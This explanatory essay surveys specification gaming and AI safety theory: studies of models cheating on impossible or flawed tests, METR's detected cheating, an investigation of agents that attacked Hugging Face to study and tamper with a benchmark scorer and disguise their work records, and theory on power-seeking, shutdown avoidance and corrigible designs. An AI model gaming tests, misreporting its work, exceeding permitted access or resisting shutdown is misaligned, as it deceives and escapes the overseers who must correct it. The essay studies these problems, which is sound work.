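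The wording may have been at fault, since an instruction to win doesn't specify what counts as winning. A model that exploits the set-up might have misread the instruction or ignored its obvious purpose. A single task also can't show how common such behaviour is. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes this criticism of existing tests of gaming, most of which cover only one fixed task, such as chess or programming with visible tests.

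Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which to test models. In one, a model must complete several tasks, each described in its own file, but one file is empty. The model learns that a program will check only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes made up a summary of an article that was missing. In another setting, a customer-service model must give every customer a link for rating its work, and it games the task by withholding the link more often from angry customers. All the leading models in the study gamed most of the eight settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least.

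They also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. On average, gaming roughly quadrupled in programming tasks and rose by 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models struggled with the more complicated tasks and so had no chance to game them.

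Some of these prompts arguably invite the behaviour. One multiple-choice prompt says that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, which a model could take as a hint about what the user wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues admit that their settings may contain ambiguities, but point out that in most of them at least one model rarely gamed the task. Telling models not to use the specific exploit brought gaming close to zero in a setting about recording sales, which suggests that clearer wording would have been enough there. The same kind of instruction helped much less in programming. Real designers would also find it harder to write such a warning, because they don't know every exploit in advance.

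### Changing the wording

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) directly tested the effect of wording. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests so that no correct program could pass. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, so that the test required 5, for example, where the specification implied 4. In the other, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it, so that the same input had to produce both 4 and 5. A model can pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

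On the shorter tasks with contradictory tests, the loosest prompt told models to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the tests unchanged. With that prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases. The strictest prompt told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to shape their code to get past it. With the strictest prompt, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and from over 85% to 33% for OpenAI's o3.

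The loosest prompt required something impossible, so its wording was clearly at fault. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time with a second prompt, which left out the demand to pass all the tests. The models may have inferred that whoever wrote the tests wanted the code to pass them. That inference is sensible in ordinary programming, where tests often help clarify a vague specification.

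The prompt's wording mattered less in larger tasks, which involve several files of real software. With contradictory tests and a strict prompt, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's to 55%. Honest misunderstanding is a poor explanation for these results. A model might believe that a single altered test is correct and the specification out of date, but contradictory tests require two different outputs for the same input, which no ordinary function returns. Some models also rewrote the tests, which the prompt had forbidden.

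For some models, changing the available options reduced cheating more than changing the wording did. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. So GPT-5 and o3 could often tell that something was wrong with the task. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero for the models tested this way, but it made them worse at ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes.

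### How cheating distorts a measurement

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into gaming while it was trying to measure something else. It wanted to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it detected cheating:

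| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underrate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it didn't show. Excluding the attempts where it cheated removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a high estimate.

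METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The tests had weaknesses that let wrong solutions pass, and the model exploited them more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect cheating rates, so its results don't isolate the model's tendency to cheat.

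Detected cheating can itself become a proxy. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If later models are caught cheating less often in tests, they may be more honest, or training may have selected for cheating that nobody detects. METR therefore says that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried. It supports OpenAI's practice of not training against what a model writes in its private reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

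### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, when about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and many used it to look for ways to cheat.

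The apparent aim of the attack was to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues say this seemed to matter more to the agents than stealing answers. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents most often said in their written reasoning that they joined the attack to learn how to trick the scorer or tamper with it.

The agents' conduct resembles the search for the nearest unblocked plan. Within hours, they had found a general way to produce the answers the tasks required. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended method. So they studied the scorer and tried to alter that record to make their answers seem legitimate, instead of giving up on cheating.

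The instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended method and said that they would fail if they used another, so the wording of the task was not to blame. The agents discussed this restriction at length and recognised that the attack was outside the task. The benchmark did contribute, because the intended method could not work in an estimated 30% to 40% of its tasks, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. As with the altered programming tests, an impossible task explains why an agent looks for another way to get a passing score, but not why it uses one it knows is forbidden.

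These conclusions about motives are somewhat uncertain. Wijk and colleagues relied on other AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made errors that took some time to find. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

Some agents may also have joined the attack because they misread who was entitled to instruct them and treated another agent's message as an order. Once the agents could exchange messages, they sent each other requests and assignments, and one researcher noted that their training had included cooperating with other agents in certain cases. But this can't explain why some agents were trying to cheat before they had received any messages.

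## Why many different goals recommend the same intermediate steps

A chess program's measure of success covers wins, draws and losses, but not electricity, memory or the program's own survival. Once the program can also act away from the board, its forecasts connect these things with its results. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technician will switch the machine off during a game, which forfeits the game. The safe line is then worth $0.8\times0.525=0.42$ instead of 0.525, so anything that keeps the machine running is worth up to 0.105 per game. Extra computing time would be worth 0.005 per game if it allowed the deeper analysis that raised the sharp line's score to 0.53.

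A program whose only goal was to draw the game would also have a reason to stay on, because a forfeited game is never a draw. But a program built to lose would have a reason to let the technician switch it off. Researchers call staying on a convergent instrumental aim, meaning that it helps with many different goals, though not all of them.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's five aims

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that even AI systems with harmless goals can do harm unless people design them carefully. He expects sufficiently advanced systems of any design to try to improve themselves, clarify their goals, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A critical blog post, *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems,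 2018), restates the worry using the example of a computer that has to win at chess and would threaten anything in its way, including people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, first argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Knowing that a machine is intelligent therefore doesn't tell us what it is ultimately after. But we may still be able to predict some of its intermediate aims, because achieving them would make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He discusses five, and gives exceptions to each:

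| Aim | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | A system that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy |
| An unchanged final goal | The system's later self will work for the same result | Partners may trust it only if it visibly adopts a new goal, such as keeping its promises |
| Better reasoning and information | It makes better decisions | It already has reliable expert advice |
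| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it returns |
| Resources | Almost any project can use matter and energy | Rivals already hold everything within reach |

The agent that refused to replace its utility function with "always 1" is an example of a system keeping its goal. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt as an exception to the aim of better reasoning. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, but they file them because not filing would get them into trouble that interferes with many of their other plans.

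In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to Bostrom's step from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The chess program's calculation could include such values too. Locking the technician out is worth at most 0.105 per game, so the program would leave him alone if its measure also counted the harm to him as a loss greater than that. If its measure ignored the harm, the program would have no reason to leave him alone.

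### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a utility for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 75% chance that the machine must stay on to reach the best one. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, the chance would be 99%.

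Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this kind of count into theorems. Their agents can see the whole state of an environment with finitely many states, and they act optimally for rewards attached to those states. They define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\!\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

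Here $V_R^*$ is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect if its reward function is $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For a far-sighted agent and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being permanently off has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in any of three states has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

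Their main results don't depend on an even distribution. They start with any reward function and consider every way to reassign its rewards among the outcomes. If the machine's four outcomes have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 arrangements. The 10 falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on another outcome in 18. Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, at least as many arrangements favour the first action as favour the second. The agent must have no other way to reach those futures. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore tends to avoid a shutdown from which it can't return. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour escaping from a nearby ghost, because death leads to a single "game over" state while survival leaves thousands of possibilities.

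Whether an agent tends to avoid being switched off depends on how far ahead it plans. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare being off with being on, and under random rewards each would be better half the time. Keeping options open is also not always harmful. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves it fewer options.

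The action that gives an agent more power is not always the better choice. In one small environment, going north gives the agent a power of 3/4 and going north-east gives it 2/3, yet north-east is best under two thirds of random reward functions. This can happen when north leads to three destinations but north-east reaches two of them sooner.

### Procedures that can be pointed at different goals

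Real systems rarely act optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimal action. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function or a number. The procedure is retargetable if, whenever a setting makes it choose from a small set of outcomes, some rearrangement of that setting makes it choose from a larger set instead. If $n$ rearrangements do this and no two ever produce the same setting, at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

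In Turner and Tadepalli's version of Pac-Man, going left means death and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Death is best in two of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, so a player that picks the best outcome survives in the other four. A player that picks the worst outcome also survives in four, and one that picks at random survives two times in three. So building a system that doesn't maximise isn't enough to remove the tendency to survive. Their theorem wouldn't apply to a procedure that always went left whatever utilities it was given, but nobody could redirect that procedure to another task. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more useful training methods will be easier to retarget, and so more likely to produce systems that seek power.

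The counting itself has little to do with power, as one of the paper's warm-up examples shows. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, it divides five opening moves into "down" and the other four. If the procedure picks the move with the highest reward, four times as many settings favour one of the other moves as favour "down". But choosing one of those moves is hardly a way of seeking power. In Pac-Man, the larger set does involve power, because it requires staying alive, and a dead player can't do anything. That connection comes from the game, and the theorem can't establish it for other cases.

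### Goals do not come from a lottery

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward. Thorstad makes this a central objection. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options raises the share of arrangements that favour a crime from a half to three quarters, but doesn't change his chance of becoming a criminal.

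He expects the same of capable machines, which should learn a good deal about morality from even imperfect training. To illustrate this, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer is decent evidence that the model understands what such an instruction leaves out, but weak evidence of how a system acts under pressure to succeed. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also recognised that the attack was outside their task.

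Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends using random goals to represent ignorance. If we have no idea what an agent wants, we have no reason to assign a high utility to one outcome rather than another. The question is then whether developers can be confident, before they deploy a system, that training has removed the default tendency to pursue power. Tarsney thinks it is unclear how hard this will be.

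Suppose training has a 90% chance of giving our four-outcome machine the intended goal, which includes accepting shutdown, and otherwise leaves it with a random goal. The chance that it prefers to stay on is then $0.1\times0.75=7.5\%$. Counting outcomes gives us only the 75%. The 10% depends on how well training works, and the 75% would be wrong if failed training usually produced a goal close to the intended one. Thorstad and those who worry about power-seeking disagree mainly about these two probabilities, and theorems about shuffled rewards can't determine them.

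### Goals that are small or soon over

A program that cares only about the current game gains from staying on until the game ends, but gains nothing from staying on afterwards. The AI researcher Richard Ngo therefore argues that instrumental convergence leads to dangerous behaviour only if an agent's goals are large enough in scale to benefit from more influence and the agent pursues that influence even when doing so leads to extreme outcomes. Very intelligent machines might be less focused on large goals than people are. Ngo notes that even human domination of the planet came from many people extending their own influence a little, by making a better tool or exploring slightly further, without anyone having to plan over centuries.

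But he also expects goals to extend beyond the tasks that shaped them. Evolution never selected people for caring about distant centuries, yet some people now try to influence what happens in those centuries. Developers will want machines for long jobs, such as running a company, which require planning over years.

Bostrom argues that even a small goal can lead to unlimited acquisition. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it had made them, then check again. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong, and each inspection halves the remaining chance. The first inspection adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability of success, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth about 0.06. If each inspection has a downside equivalent to losing 0.1 percentage points, the machine stops after three. If inspections have no downside and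 the machine has nothing better to do, it never stops, a condition Bostrom states himself. The example shows that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour, but that a small downside to each inspection is enough to limit the damage.

### How many ways are there to be off?

The count also depends on how one divides the world into outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that a machine can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contained nine outcomes and the "stay on" side three, our machine would prefer Dreamland under random utilities three times in four. If Dreamland were large enough, the machine would prefer it under nearly every random goal.

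Defenders of the theorems then face an awkward choice. They can accept that developers could make machines harmless by teaching them about Dreamland, or they can reply that a sensible machine would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. Thorstad sympathises with that reply but thinks it abandons the counting argument. If the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, it is hard to see why the fact that shutdown is a single state should. We have to know something about what the machine values to decide which differences count, and assuming random goals was supposed to make that unnecessary.

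One reason to stay on doesn't involve counting. If the machine can enter Dreamland tomorrow as easily as today, staying on for a day keeps every option it had. Any goal that is indifferent to the delay rates staying on at least as highly as entering Dreamland today, however one divides up the states. This claim is weaker, since many goals may rate the two equally, but Thorstad's objection doesn't defeat it. It also explains why irreversibility matters so much in these arguments.

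### From open options to power over people

An agent could avoid shutdown without trying to take over. According to Thorstad, the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is useful for saving whales as well as for conquest.

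According to Tarsney, Dmitri Gallow accepts in *Instrumental Divergence* that some instrumental aims are convergent but doesn't count power-seeking among them. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds some tendency to keep options open, but that disempowering people could close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent biased against giving up options also need not be biased towards making them as secure as possible. For example, a machine might decline to press its own off switch without devoting any resources to guarding it. Gallow concludes that predicting a problematic kind of power-seeking requires more substantial assumptions about what agents are like and what they want.

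Bostrom makes some of those assumptions explicit. He predicts unlimited acquisition by a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has technology such as self-copying space probes. Once it has built one working probe, gathering more resources takes very little effort, so even a slight benefit justifies it. People could get in its way, and their bodies contain matter it could use. He allows that an agent without such technology, or one competing with equals, may find expansion not worthwhile.

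Tarsney's own analysis partly supports both sides. Earlier theorems assumed particular kinds of reward or environment, but he considers any finite decision tree and any utility function over its final outcomes. He still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always say which of its options gives it more power.

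For example, suppose one option lets an agent choose between outcomes $A$ and $B$, and another lets it choose between $C$ and $D$. Neither offers more power in general, and under random utilities each is better half the time. Now add an option that lets the agent choose freely among all four. This option is at least as good as the others under every utility function, so we can predict that the agent will have no reason to refuse it, even if we don't know its goal. Tarsney therefore finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

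## Choice rules that do not maximise

A measure of success scores the available actions, and a separate choice rule selects one of them. The rule need not select the action with the highest score. A chess program that can edit the file recording its result would edit it if it always chose the highest-scoring action. Several proposals for safer AI change how the system uses the measure instead of trying to perfect it.

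### Accepting anything good enough

A system that satisfices accepts any option whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose the chess program accepts anything with an expected score of at least 0.5. The safe line passes at 0.525 and the sharp line fails at 0.47, but editing the file scores 1 and passes too. The rule does not favour the safe line over the edit. If the program takes the first acceptable option it finds, its behaviour depends on the order of its search. If it picks at random, and knows nine ways to alter the file and one acceptable way to play chess, it cheats in nine games out of ten on average.

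A modest threshold can even require a drastic plan. When there was a 20% chance that a technician would switch the machine off, the safe line was worth only 0.42, below the threshold. Locking him out restored the score to 0.525, so the program may play safe only if it locks him out. To avoid this, the designer would have to know in advance how well the program can do by decent means.

The designer could apply the threshold to the result instead, and tell the program to get at least a draw. The program must then choose between plans that achieve this with different probabilities. If it picks the most probable plan, it is maximising again, and will prefer an edit that is certain to work over the safe line's 95%. If it must be 99.9% sure of success, it can't rely on ordinary chess, and even after a win it may keep checking that the server recorded the result correctly. If it must be completely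 certain, it will never stop checking, like Bostrom's machine that keeps counting its 32 paperclips. If it only has to be 90% sure, it can stop, but the edit is acceptable again.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes doing without a utility function altogether. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives the system a target for its average result. A chess program with a target of 0.5 could meet it by playing the safe line in about 55% of its games and the sharp line in the rest. It could also meet it by editing the file in half its games and resigning the other half, so the system needs another rule in addition to the target.

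*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making a system optimise less strongly is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because it weakens all of the system's planning, good and bad. Shortening the planning horizon is more selective, since it need not hurt performance on short tasks. The paper cites Farquhar and colleagues, who found that short-sighted training combined with approval feedback can stop language-model agents from learning to game their reward over several steps.

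### Sampling from trusted actions

A satisficer might also build a maximiser, because a machine that gets the highest possible score will certainly reach the threshold. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a rule that can avoid this, which its inventor, Jessica Taylor, called quantilizing. The designer starts with a distribution of trusted actions, such as how often people would take each action in the same situation. The system sorts these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. People rarely build maximisers, so a quantilizer rarely builds one, however well that action scores.

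The rule limits the expected harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution. The best fraction has a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer multiplies the probabilities inside it by $1/q$ to make them add up to 1, and gives everything outside it zero. (An action on the boundary may count only in part.) No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If the harm $h(a)$ is never negative, it follows that

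$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\le\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer chooses $a$. With $q=0.01$ and an average harm of 0.0001 in the trusted distribution, the expected harm is at most 0.01.

Suppose one person in 10,000 would edit the result file, and an edited file counts as a harm of 1. Editing has the highest score, so it falls within the best 1% of actions and makes up a hundredth of that 1%. The quantilizer therefore edits the file in one game out of a hundred, whereas a maximiser edits it in every game. But if the designer lowers $q$ to 0.0001 for stronger play, the quantilizer also edits the file every time. The quantilizer also never plays a move that no person would play, which excludes brilliant new ideas as well as bad ones.

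With a 1% chance of editing the file in each game, the quantilizer has a 63% chance of editing it at least once over a hundred games, compared with 1% for a person. The limit also loosens when harm requires several unusual steps. If a plan needs three independent choices, and the system quantilizes each separately with $q=0.01$, the whole plan can become a million times as likely. MIRI reports that Taylor's paper shows quantilizers doing badly in repeated games.

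The assumption that harm is never negative also matters. Suppose 99 out of every 100 trusted actions do hidden good worth 1, and the other does hidden harm worth 99. The hidden effects average to zero, but if the harmful action also scores best, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ picks it every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when there is a cap on how much hidden good an action can do. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the trusted behaviour has any guarantee.

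Carey also tried the rule on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the trusted actions. In a pinball game, for example, a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. In all three tasks the maximiser gamed its measure, and the quantilizers did better than it by the designer's standard. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The quantilizers learned from limited samples, so they only approximated the rule.

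Another problem is finding a trustworthy distribution to sample from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking a language model what a good person would do, taking many samples and keeping the best. With $q=0.01$, this takes about 100 samples per decision. The post argues that the gain is small for that many samples, and that stricter selection moves further from the behaviour people trusted. With enough samples, one might come from the model playing a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a brilliant biologist. A reader answered that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, not safer than the language model itself. By that standard the idea still works, provided the task doesn't need much selection. A quantilizer still needs a measure of success to rank the actions, though errors in the measure do less damage than they would in a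 maximiser.

### Acts that no result can justify

A designer could also forbid certain acts outright, whatever their value. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) defends such prohibitions partly as a precaution against mistakes in the measure of value. Suppose developers think there is one chance in a million that they would really want a system to kill millions of people, and one in a hundred that the system will wrongly conclude that it should. If the system then proposes the killing, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that it is wrong, so a ban is far more likely to prevent a mistake than to block something the developers would want.

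Prohibitions might also help when the system's reasoning is correct by its own measure. If the resources that keep a hundred people happy could support a million artificial beings, each ten times happier, a machine that maximised well-being would replace the people. Its designers could try to make it believe that humans are uniquely valuable, but from that false belief the machine might infer that human DNA is what matters, and fill the world with unconscious creatures that have it. A machine with a duty not to kill could believe that the replacement was an improvement and still not carry it out.

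The ban is hard to apply to acts that might kill someone but probably won't, or probably will but might not. If it covers only acts that are certain to kill, it allows the machine to take a 90% risk of killing someone, but if it covers any risk at all, the machine can't drive to the supermarket. Similarly, a chess program that must never risk damaging the result file can't send a move.

Barrington proposes calculating the expected number of violations and rounding it. If the program rounds to the nearest hundredth, a risk of 0.4% counts as zero, and the program can choose its move by the usual scores. But 250 such moves would produce one violation on average. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the system has taken some risk, which would address this but requires the system to track its past risks.

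More oddly, rounding can require an act that the agent would refuse to do after learning the facts, whatever they turned out to be. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her but prevent many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. A 1% risk rounds to zero here, so Ronnie should pull the trigger in case it saves the others. But if he knew that the first chamber was loaded, he would be forbidden to pull the trigger, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to.

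This result violates a condition equivalent to independence. Barrington accepts it because Ronnie's duty depends on how much risk he knowingly takes. That is a fair account of the duty, but it gives Ronnie a reason not to look in the chamber. A machine built this way could have a reason to avoid learning which of its acts are forbidden.

To keep training from eroding the prohibitions, Barrington points out, developers can reward the decision instead of the result. They could penalise a medical system for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% risk of death, even when the patient recovers. Another design has one module that maximises and a second that vetoes its unacceptable proposals. The first module will learn to propose whatever gets past the second, so the designer has to describe the forbidden acts well. Barrington mentions a machine that is forbidden to kill people and instead makes them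 miserable enough to kill themselves. The designer of such a system still has to define winning, as well as the acts that are forbidden even when they would help the system win.

### Deferring to a person who knows the goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) keeps the maximising rule but makes the system uncertain about what it is maximising. A robot's goal is whatever is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can carry out an act, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

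Suppose the act is worth $+10$ to the human with probability 0.6 and $-10$ with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $6-4=2$, and switching off is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake, she will allow the act when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth $0.6\times10=6$. If she decides wrongly at rate $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6\times10(1-e)-0.4\times10e=6-10e.$$

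This falls below 2 once $e$ is above 0.4, and the robot then does better to ignore her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The result requires the robot to treat the human's decision as evidence about what she wants. If the off switch triggered at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and have no reason to leave it connected.

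The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot learns. If it is 95% sure that the act is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth $9.5-10e$, so it will override a human who errs more than 5% of the time. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting defers only if the human is wrong less often than it expects to be. Sometimes people want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that was certain of the goal would defer only to a human who never erred. In their model of human error, mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, which helps in the cases that matter most.

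Some apparent human error can also come from how developers ask questions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who must pick between two options she can't rank. Asked again later, she may pick the other one, and the machine will treat this as a mistake. If a fifth of her comparisons were like this and she answered them at random, about 10% of her answers would look like mistakes, enough for the robot that is 95% confident to overrule her. Letting people answer that they can't compare the options removes this source of apparent error.

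A more serious objection is that the robot's uncertainty may be about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines the framework behind the off-switch game and gives an example in which a risky act is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a cautious act is worth 1. The human knows which case she is in, and the robot should learn this from her instructions. But there is a 10% chance that its code contains a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at $+54$. The risky act then looks better than the cautious one in both cases, and nothing she tells the robot can change its choice. The error coincides with the bad case 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The most she could gain from the robot is 2, so she would do better not to use it.

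Carey finds that automatic shutdown on command solves the problem in this example. The human can order the cautious act, then order a shutdown if the system disobeys, and this policy is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty system will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down makes sound systems shut down too. If the reward exactly equals what the system would lose, the system is indifferent, and any small benefit, such as reusing the button's parts, is enough reason to avoid the button.

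These examples don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the system's beliefs about the goal are correct apart from what it has yet to learn. But people want an off switch mainly for when something in the system has gone wrong, including those beliefs. Carey therefore argues for shutdown mechanisms that rely on one small, verified component. The off-switch design requires a sound account of how human behaviour reveals what winning is, though nobody has to write down a definition. Consulting people also takes time, so a chess program that consulted its captain before every move would lose on the clock.

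### Having no preference about shutdown

A system would not need a reason to permit shutdown if it had no preference about shutdown. Thornley has proved a theorem that shows how demanding this condition is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates it for an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or try to stop people from pressing it. The agent has transitive preferences, plans by backward induction, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will try to prevent the pressing, and if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed, it will press the button itself. According to Benavoli and colleagues' summary of a second result, an agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

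Thornley proposes to solve this by leaving some outcomes unranked. The agent has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. A chess program of this kind would prefer winning a full game to losing one, and a good position to a bad one if the technician stops the game at move 20. It would have no preference between a game that ends at move 20 and one that runs to move 60. If locking the technician out takes some effort, doing so makes both the short game and the long one slightly worse for the program, so it does not lock him out.

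For the same reason, it wouldn't spend anything on a backup battery, even if its owners would want one. It still needs a measure of success for games of each length, and developers still have to find a way to train these gaps into it and keep them there.

Thorstad questions whether the agent's preference must stay the same when someone asks it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when asked. Benavoli and colleagues similarly let the value of shutting down depend on the instruction, and give that instruction strict priority over the task. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact above the task. He proves that the resulting agent behaves well in a version of the off-switch game where it sees only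 part of the situation.

Strict priority makes small risks a problem again, because the chess program might spend all its time guarding its off switch against one-in-a-billion faults. Treating those risks as zero, or applying the priority only to orders people have actually given, would weaken the guarantee.

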